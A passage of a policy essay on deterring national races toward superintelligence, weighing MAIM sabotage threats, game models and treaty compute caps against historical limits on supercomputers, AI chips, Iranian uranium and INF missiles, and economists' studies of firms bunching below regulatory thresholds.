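MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined state. Developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model, and an attack seldom reaches all the relevant hardware. MIRI cites Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raise a more basic problem. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or a rival sabotages it. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the state may as well continue and risk sabotage.

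The inequality makes this precise. Pure denial adds no punishment, so S is zero, and the only thing holding the state back is the cost of the attempt, K. The state goes ahead when

p × B > K

Suppose a state must give up 50 units of value to attempt an AI project, and success is worth 100. Rivals can deter it by pushing its chance of success below 50%. If success is worth 1,000, they have to push that chance below 5%. The larger the prize, the closer to perfect the sabotage must be. Yet MAIM rests on the premise that the prize is enormous, because otherwise no rival would risk a war to stop the project. A prize that large also makes the target willing to proceed despite a low chance of success.

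Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that continued anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. If rivals reserved their harshest threats for a recursion, the state might choose safer methods. These are reasonable arguments for slowing a rival, but they don't support the original claim that states will restrain themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that no state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected a robust response. For the reason just given, a response robust enough to deter a state would probably have to include punishment from the top of the ladder. MIRI reaches the same conclusion and considers such threats far more likely to escalate.

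Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to MAIM but expect it to be temporary. Algorithms and chips keep improving, and this progress does not depend on a few large sites. With enough improvement, developers could pass today's frontier without a giant data centre, perhaps by spreading the work over many smaller ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence can slow progress but is unlikely to halt it permanently. They think the delay could be valuable if researchers use it to make AI safer.

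Hendrycks and Khoja largely agree, since they want MAIM to last only "for some years" until states move to something more verifiable. The argument is a stronger objection to a fixed threshold. A government that sabotaged every training run above 10^27 FLOP would have to keep lowering that threshold as efficiency improved, and each reduction would cover more data centres, including many doing ordinary commercial work.

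### Would anyone believe the threat?

States can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that nuclear war now is a greater risk than future American dominance. MAIM also requires governments to stop regarding the training of a large model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage.

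Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will come to see sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. They say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Delaney adds that a state could show it was serious by escalating one step at a time.

Norms can change, but perhaps too late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a government might not understand the new rules, or might strike because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system at a particular site. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. During such a crisis, each side would have more reason to suspect the worst of the other.

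The objection is much stronger against physical strikes than against espionage and cyberattacks, which states already carry out against each other. This is a problem for MAIM because espionage and cyberattacks, the threats a rival would most readily believe, are also the least likely to do more than delay a project.

### Putting odds on it

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks MAIM into three claims and says how likely he finds each:

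- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60%).
- If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.

He lists evidence for and against each claim. His evidence against the first is that even a superintelligence might fail to neutralise every nuclear weapon, and that many influential people in China doubt current methods will lead to superintelligence. His evidence against the third is that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

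Breaking the argument up like this shows where people disagree, but small changes in the estimates change the total a lot. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. The claims also affect one another, as Delaney says, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate. His second claim counts only delays that attacks cause, so it would miss the clearest success for deterrence, in which the threat alone keeps the United States from starting to race and China has nothing to attack.

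The 25% estimate is one informed person's opinion, and it covers only a delay of six months or more. Delaney thinks verification would mostly determine whether the standoff then lasted for years.

### Game models and exercises

Game-theoretic models make the assumptions in such arguments easier to see. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out one state's payoffs as advocates of racing see them, then revise those payoffs to reflect the dangers of a race and doubt that winning would bring domination.

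| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as advocates see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise it | 3 | 1 |

On the advocates' numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and end up worse off than if neither had. On the revised numbers, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races. A state with any doubt about its rival's restraint should therefore race, unless its own restraint makes the rival more likely to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe that restraint does have this effect, and that deterrence and cooperation can strengthen it.

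The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. When the game is played once, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two states sabotage each other instead. This supports MAIM's prediction of sabotage but not its prediction of restraint.

Playing a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can make cooperation stable, because a state that cheats loses its partner's cooperation in later rounds. With the advocates' payoffs, a state that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if the chance of another round is at least one half. But a state that expects superintelligence to settle the contest does not expect another round, so the prospect of future cooperation gives it little reason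 not to cheat.

A 2025 model suggests that fear of catastrophe may not help either. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the comparison is with a state considering a nuclear first strike. The state strikes only if the prize is worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where I is the cost of striking, π the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons first, and D the damage if that fails. With I at 10, π at 0.5 and D at 100, the prize must be worth 120. If D rises to 1,000, it must be worth 1,020. In the model's AGI race, by contrast, D has no effect on the threshold. A state that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, because its rival will go ahead anyway. MAIM's supporters would reject that assumption, since a state that can sabotage its rival does reduce the danger by stopping the race. The result shows what happens if sabotage fails.

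Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from a model with no sabotage or penalties. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Their choices depend on four variables: the gap between their capabilities, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain they are about what superintelligence requires, and C, the harm from losing control of it. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

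A simplified version with two equal states shows why C matters. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C, and a state racing alone is almost sure to win. If the rival pauses, pausing too is worth 0.5, because each state has an even chance of winning later. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, so it is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is therefore better only if C is above about 2.3, meaning that a catastrophe is more than twice as bad as winning is good. If the rival races, and two racers are no more dangerous than one, the state faces the same 15% risk whether it races or pauses. C then doesn't affect the choice, and racing is better because it gives the state a chance of winning. A high C thus makes a joint pause stable, but a joint race is stable too, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other to pause.

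In the full model, a state will also pause even while its rival races if C is high enough. When the two sides are nearly level and C is not high enough, racing is the only stable outcome. A state that expects to win races if it thinks the danger is small. If it takes the danger seriously, it may pause, since it will probably win later anyway, and the weaker state may then race to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing open letters from scientists and public opinion polls. These are weak evidence of what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and some of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

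MIRI's essay reports that in two tabletop games with human players, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept building AI, but more slowly. Its author had not yet seen sabotage halt development in a game, but cautions that the sample is small. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the format of RAND's exercises, in which participants discuss how the United States should respond to a crisis that has already begun. These exercises can reveal what officials would need to know in a crisis, but not whether an earlier threat would have prevented it.

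### Treaty caps

A treaty cap would replace the disputed line in MAIM with a number. MIRI had suggested drawing the line earlier, at things a rival can count, such as advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty MIRI published along those lines in November 2025, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

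The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold, which triggers duties rather than a ban. The cap is also lower than the compute used to train models anyone can already download, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and they chose a low number because a cap set too high could be disastrous. Since better algorithms would make models under the cap more capable each year, the draft also restricts AI research and lets the parties change the numbers.

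Other proposals differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, only four of which give a figure. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP, while Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals set the limit at 10^27, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Aguirre's proposal, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), also limits running a finished model to 10^20 FLOP per second. For a distilled model, it counts the compute of the larger model that supplied the training data, so a developer cannot get under the cap by copying from a system above it.

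The level of a compute cap affects how easily a state could cheat. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 1,000 H100 chips would take about a month to perform 10^24 operations, while reaching 10^27 within a year would take roughly 80,000 chips. A low cap leaves more room for error about what is dangerous, but a state could violate it with a small installation that is easier to hide. Raising the cap makes it easier to police but permits much more powerful models.

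Writing down either figure would not by itself deter a state that expects to win. A clear number can raise d and r, because other states can more easily agree that a violation has happened and that they should respond. But it doesn't change B, the value of winning, or the violator's estimate of its chances. The leading state also loses the most under a cap. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead, and they admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They expect governments to sign only after coming to fear superintelligence more than they want it, which corresponds to the high C in Roussel and colleagues' model.

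Hendrycks and colleagues object that a moratorium would be "toothless" without verification and that some states would break it unless somebody threatened force. Enforcement under MIRI's draft treaty could escalate from sanctions to disrupting a violator's project. That is the same last resort as MAIM's, so MIRI's own doubts about sabotage apply to the treaty too. But other states could act much earlier under the treaty than they could against a recursion, because a violator would first have to gather chips and then pass a limit far below the current frontier.

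The two plans therefore need many of the same tools, including inspections to make MAIM's threats credible and threats to back up the treaty's inspections. Diplomacy has at least begun. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

A third approach borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries whose AI regulation met the standards of a new international agency could import the most advanced chips. The proposed regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP only triggers scrutiny, and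 Belfield expects it to rise as models grow.

The agreement would deter states by threatening their chip imports, a form of denial through the supply chain. Belfield notes that only one to three companies control many steps in making AI chips, whereas each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The agreement would therefore have power over countries that must import chips. It would have less over China, to the extent that China can make its own, and very little over the United States, whose allies and companies would run the system. Belfield proposes that a US-led project carry out the largest training runs, which would make the agreement easier for Washington to accept but leave the state most likely to win largely unrestrained. He acknowledges that major improvements in algorithms, or in training across scattered sites, would weaken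 the approach.

### What argument can establish without cases

Reasoning alone can show that some hopes for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are incompatible. For example, MAIM's supporters can't consistently hope that the advantage from advanced AI is great enough for the rival to risk war over it, but too small for the leader to risk sabotage. New intelligence about either country would not make these hopes compatible. A model can also show which assumption produces a result.

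Reasoning alone cannot establish how strong each effect is. Sabotage has a fair chance of working if recursive self-improvement takes years, but the threat is nearly useless if the process takes weeks. Deterrence also depends on how well spies can see into a laboratory and how much danger a leader will accept.

We can't learn much from the fact that states do not yet openly threaten each other's AI projects. MIRI asks why they have gone no further than export controls. Perhaps no project has frightened a rival enough yet, or perhaps governments do not reason the way MAIM requires. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, a comparison that can at least be checked against what happened.

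## Historical cases: fixed limits on computers, chips and weapons

Governments set fixed limits on dangerous technology long before AI laws existed. In four cases, both the limit and the other side's response are well documented. Two concern computing hardware that the United States tried to keep from its rivals. The third concerns Iran's nuclear programme, and the fourth is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missile.

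### Supercomputers, 1992 to 2006

In 1992 the US Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as one that could perform 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export anything faster. This was a limit on speed, unlike a training compute threshold.

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) write in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, that the US government worried that Russia, China and other countries would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons and simulate their explosions. From 1996 the limit on computer exports depended on the destination. American firms could sell to Western Europe and Japan without a licence and could sell almost nothing to Iran or Iraq. Most of the argument was about a middle group that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Sales to these countries needed a licence if the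 computer exceeded 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), or 2,000 if the buyer was military.

Nobody had shown that a computer became dangerous at any of these speeds. Engineers designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of its time, on a 958-MTOPS machine. Simulating a nuclear explosion also takes data from real tests, which few countries have. A study the government commissioned in 1995 recommended basing the limits on what important military tasks required. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that officials raised the limits based on which computers were already available.

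McLoughlin and Fergusson record how the limit for civilian buyers in the middle group rose:

| Change announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Officials raised the limit from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS in ten years, the equivalent of doubling it about once a year. They had little choice, because ordinary computers kept getting faster. By 2004 most new desktop machines ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold for a high-performance computer, so the original limit would have covered almost every new office computer.

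The limit applied to each computer separately, so buyers could also link many cheap machines, each below the limit, into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" for this reason. People had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts while the limit was 28,000.

Officials disagreed about how much clustering mattered. Staff at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. A 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine, while the State Department thought clustering had made the controls unworkable. Clustering was therefore a way to avoid the limit, but it had drawbacks.

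Some buyers evaded the licence requirement. After the United States refused several sales to Russia for nuclear work, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers and installed them at the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Moving them to a civilian computing centre took two years of negotiation. Congress required the Commerce Department to check on machines after delivery, but by January 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue.

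Officials also made mistakes in the other direction. They justified the 2002 increase by predicting that ten manufacturers would soon sell servers that reached about 190,000 MTOPS using 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO contacted all ten for its report *Export Controls* (2002) and found only one making such a server. The prediction had come from the industry that wanted the limit raised. GAO added that the increase would let countries of concern buy computers they had found difficult to build themselves, which suggests that the old limit was still hindering them.

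The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a measure that at least 33 countries had agreed through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum for coordinating export controls. The new measure counted high-precision arithmetic and gave extra weight to specialised vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. This was meant to separate custom-built supercomputers from commercial machines. The new limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", but GAO reported in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that it could not work out why officials had chosen that figure. Of 29 computers that Commerce had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 no longer needed a licence. In 2009 the Wassenaar countries agreed to raise the new limit too, according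 to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

The controls may have slowed some military projects, but they did not stop China from building leading supercomputers. In November 2010, Tianhe-1A, a Chinese machine built with processors from the American companies Intel and Nvidia, became the fastest in the world.

### AI chips for China since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits at once:

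- **Processing performance of 4,800.** This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on.
- **Link speed of 600 gigabytes per second.** This is how fast the chip can exchange data with other chips.

These numbers closely matched Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI. It could perform 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its links ran at 600 gigabytes per second. Link speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Requiring both conditions also spared gaming chips, which are fast but not built to work in large groups.

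Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which were versions of the A100 and the newer H100 with links of only 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Both kept the processing power that mattered for AI, but Nvidia could sell them without a licence because they met only one of the two conditions that triggered the licence requirement. The controls were meant to hold back Chinese developers, but Nvidia had to comply with them, and it wanted to keep its customers.

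A year later BIS dropped link speed and applied the 4,800 limit to processing performance alone. It also added a limit on performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this, a company could have sold several small, powerful chips in place of one large one. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "gray zone" for chips somewhat below the main limits, which sellers had to report to BIS before exporting.

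Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the gray zone as well. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368. The gray zone began at 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's density is about 2.9. The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training, but Nvidia gave it very fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. The new limits had been written with training in mind, and neither covered memory speed.

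From 2025, US policy depended less on numerical limits and more on negotiation. Feith, a critic of the administration's reversal on H20 sales, told Congress that it blocked them in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. In August, the Trump administration approved the sales on condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds. In December, it also allowed sales of the H200, a full-strength chip from the same generation as the H100. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers.

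The Chinese government then became an obstacle. Two months after Trump's decision, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, a US official said in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy them, but the companies held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips. Several large internet companies did receive about 10,000 H200s each. In November 2026 about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

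Chinese companies also rented computing power abroad. The limits restricted chip sales, and for years it appeared that a company in China could lawfully use restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes demand falling in China while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. BIS now maintains that renting the chips this way has been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies.

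A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 sets another fixed limit, this one on renting. A supplier needs a licence to provide chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a calculation that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 750 H100s could perform the 4 × 10^24 operations behind DeepSeek-R1 in about five months and reach the EU's 10^25 in a little over a year. A company under the limit could therefore still train a substantial model, but slowly. The rule did not change the limits for individual chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim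 Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The evidence on how much chip export limits have held back Chinese developers is mixed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s. The slower links between these chips didn't stop its engineers, but they had to put considerable effort into reducing the data sent over them. Some developers may also have used chips that were never legal to export to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models which suggest they were trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. US officials had already made that claim about DeepSeek.

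People in the industry nonetheless say the controls constrain them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China". Companies that benefit from looser controls have reason to complain, but they would have little reason to complain about a rule that had no effect. The controls also encouraged Chinese firms to develop their own chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that some US officials supported H200 sales partly to slow that effort.

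### Israel's line on Iranian uranium

On 27 September 2012, Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He said the world must stop Iran before it finished the second stage of enriching uranium for a bomb. He gave no weight, but analysts generally took the limit to be about 240 to 250 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, which would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment.

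Enriching uranium means raising the share of its rarer form, uranium-235, which makes up about 1 in 140 atoms of natural uranium. To reach 20%, or 1 in 5, a plant has to remove about 135 of the other 139 atoms. Reaching the 90% used in weapons means removing only about 4 more, so most of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 20%. Netanyahu also argued that enrichment plants were the part of the programme the world could see, because international inspectors visited them, whereas Iran could build a detonator in a small workshop.

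Iran kept producing uranium enriched to 20% but turned much of it into a solid oxide, which it used to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Oxide did not count towards the 250 kg because a plant cannot enrich it without converting it back into gas. By November 2013 Iran had made about 410 kg of the gas, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but held only about 196 kg. Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, had said a year earlier that the conversion delayed the moment of decision by eight to ten months.

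Meanwhile, the rest of the programme grew, with installed centrifuges rising from about 11,500 in August 2012 to about 19,000 in November 2013. With more centrifuges, Iran could enrich its much larger stock of low-enriched uranium to weapons grade faster, and would need less 20% material. Iran was getting closer to a bomb while staying below the line. Altman calls a line with this weakness incomplete.

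Iran's leaders may have kept the stockpile below 250 kg out of fear, because it suited their plans, or both. The second reason is plausible because Iran had started converting uranium before Netanyahu's speech and needed reactor fuel.

Israel never formally revised the number. Diplomats replaced it with broader limits, first in an interim deal in November 2013 and then in the 2015 nuclear agreement. The agreement capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile at 300 kg, and limited the number of centrifuges. The stockpile cap counted uranium in other chemical forms, which closed the gap Iran had used. Iran also accepted closer inspection and received sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, and Iran first exceeded the stockpile cap in July 2019.

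By late 2022 Iran held more uranium enriched to 20% than the 2012 line would have allowed, and some enriched to 60%. Iran blamed Israel for several acts of sabotage in this period, but Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants until June 2025. By then Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This history is a discouraging test of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because sabotage and threats delayed Iran but did not persuade it to stop, and the confrontation eventually became a war.

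### The INF Treaty

In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which set a limit of zero on both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. Both sides feared these missiles because they could hit targets across Europe within minutes, leaving leaders almost no time to check whether a warning was real.

Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, when some of his officials expected Moscow to refuse. Negotiators later considered letting each side keep 100 warheads on them outside Europe, but dropped the idea in 1987, partly because a complete ban was easier to verify. Any missile an inspector finds under a ban proves a violation, whereas under a limit the inspector has to work out whether the missile is permitted. A country also cannot openly test banned missiles or train crews to fire them,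 which makes a secret force hard to keep in working order.

The United States and the Soviet Union both complied with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The treaty placed the same obligations on both sides, though the Soviet Union had more missiles to destroy, and it removed a threat that each side feared from the other. For 13 years American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of it, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage much like one in the banned SS-20, so satellites alone could not have shown whether it was also making SS-20s.

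The ban did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and both countries kept those. The negotiators had left them out knowingly, and this gap gave neither side an advantage that the other could not accept.

Nobody ever changed the range limits, and there was little technological reason to, because 500 kilometres is the same distance now as it was in 1987.

Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. According to US intelligence, Russia had used an exception that allowed tests of sea- and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. It tested the 9M729 to a banned distance from a fixed launcher, then to less than 500 km from a mobile one, so that each test looked permissible by itself. Russia denied this and said the missile could fly only 480 km. Its main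 complaint against the United States was that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles.

China also strained the treaty. It had never joined and had built many missiles in the banned range, so the United States was observing a limit that did not apply to its main rival in Asia. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019 and 16 days later tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

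### Why some limits held

The INF Treaty lasted 31 years, and even by the American account Russia complied for about 20 of them. The 2015 Iran agreement held while both sides complied. The MTOPS limits, the first two sets of chip limits and Netanyahu's line either gave way much sooner or stayed formally intact but no longer served their purpose.

Some fixed limits become outdated as technology improves. A computer at the 7,000 MTOPS limit was powerful in 1996 but an ordinary desktop in 2004. Unlike a limit on missile range, a fixed limit on training compute has the same problem, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

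How closely the limit matched what people feared also mattered. Israel feared an Iranian bomb, but its line covered one chemical form of uranium at one level of enrichment. BIS feared advanced Chinese AI, but at first it measured link speed. In both cases the other side reduced the measured quantity and kept most of what it wanted. The 2015 agreement was harder to get around because it limited several quantities together, so Iran could not cut one and freely increase the others.

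Inspection helped, but it could not make up for a poorly chosen limit. Inspectors carefully measured Iran's stockpile of 20% enriched uranium throughout 2013 and found that Iran stayed below the limit while its ability to make a bomb increased.

The longer-lasting limits also gave each party a reason to comply. Under the INF Treaty, Moscow and Washington each removed missiles aimed at the other, and Iran obtained relief from sanctions in its own agreement. The export controls offered Chinese buyers nothing, and the American companies that had to apply them lost sales. A treaty cap on training runs would bind the United States and China equally, as the INF Treaty bound its parties. But any cap above zero would leave many large training runs legal, and inspectors would have to tell those apart from the forbidden ones.

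### How far four cases can be trusted

The INF Treaty combined a complete ban, intrusive inspection and equal obligations, so we can't tell from its success which of these mattered most. The treaty may have lasted because, for two decades, neither side badly wanted the missiles it banned. It came into force as the Cold War was ending, when both sides had little use for them, and Russia apparently broke the ban once it wanted such weapons again.

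These cases are also well known because something dramatic happened in them. A limit that discouraged a government from starting a project would leave little trace, so well-known cases may make fixed limits look worse than they are. Four cases are too few to correct for this bias, and the AI chip case is still ongoing.

Above all, nobody can observe what would have happened without these limits. Without the chip controls, China might have had far more computing power, or it might have invested less in its own chips. Without Israel's threats, Iran might have built a bomb by 2013, or it might have done exactly what it did.

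The firmest conclusion about cause and effect is that a threshold can change what a company builds, even when its effect on the targeted country remains uncertain. When BIS limited chips' link speed, Nvidia cut link speed to just below the limit, and it did the same with processing performance when BIS limited that. Those designs are hard to explain without the rules.

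## Natural experiments: how firms behave near a regulatory line

Nvidia designed chips to fall just below a legal limit, but one company's products can't show how firms in general respond to such limits. Economists have studied these responses in much larger groups of firms, using thresholds in labour, securities and banking law. These studies are natural experiments because firms just above and just below a threshold would probably be much alike without the rule, even though nobody assigned them at random to be regulated or exempt.

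### Counting firms on each side

Suppose a law applies to firms with 50 or more employees. Without the law, the number of firms would fall smoothly as size increases. An economist can fit a curve to firms well away from the threshold, use it to predict how many firms there should be near 50 employees, and compare the prediction with the actual count. In this invented example, the two differ only near the threshold:

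| Employees | Firms predicted | Firms counted |
|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | 110 | 110 |
| 45–49 | 100 | 130 |
| 50–54 | 91 | 61 |
| 55–59 | 83 | 83 |

There are 30 more firms than predicted just below the 50-employee threshold and 30 fewer just above it. Thirty firms probably stayed below the threshold to avoid the law, a response economists call bunching.

The method assumes that the distribution of firm sizes would be smooth without the law and that firms far from the threshold ignore it. Researchers can check the first assumption by looking at whether firms bunched at the threshold before the law existed, or whether they bunch at round numbers where no rule takes effect.

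A lack of bunching is harder to interpret. Dharmapala (2023) explains in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* that it may mean the rule costs firms little, or that the rule is expensive but staying below the threshold costs even more.

### French firms and the fiftieth employee

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates what these laws cost by combining data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 with a model in which more able managers run larger firms. In this model, the more firms stay at 49 employees to avoid the laws, the more the laws must cost.

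They estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, or €46,000 a year for a firm with a wage bill of €2 million. They estimated the cost to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the burden.

### American companies and the $75 million line

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 requires a company's managers to assess its internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate, and requires an outside auditor to attest to them. Regulators repeatedly postponed both requirements for companies with a public float below $75 million, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's attestation. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by managers, directors or large shareholders.

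*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies on either side of the float threshold. Because some companies might have manipulated their 2004 float to escape the rule, Iliev used their float from 2002, before they could react to it. Section 404 made reported earnings more conservative, but it imposed costs and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. An early draft of the paper, quoted in Sequence Inc.'s *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2007), estimated that the rule raised average annual audit fees from $370,700 to $882,300.

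Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, asked whether companies deliberately stayed small. They compared exempt companies with covered ones worth less than $150 million. The covered companies had little reason to care about the $75 million threshold, because for most of the period they could escape the rule only if their float and revenue stayed below $25 million for two years. Using 6,946 annual observations, they found that the exempt companies' chance of being below $75 million a year later rose by 8.5 percentage points relative to the covered companies between 1999–2001, before the Act, and 2003–2005.

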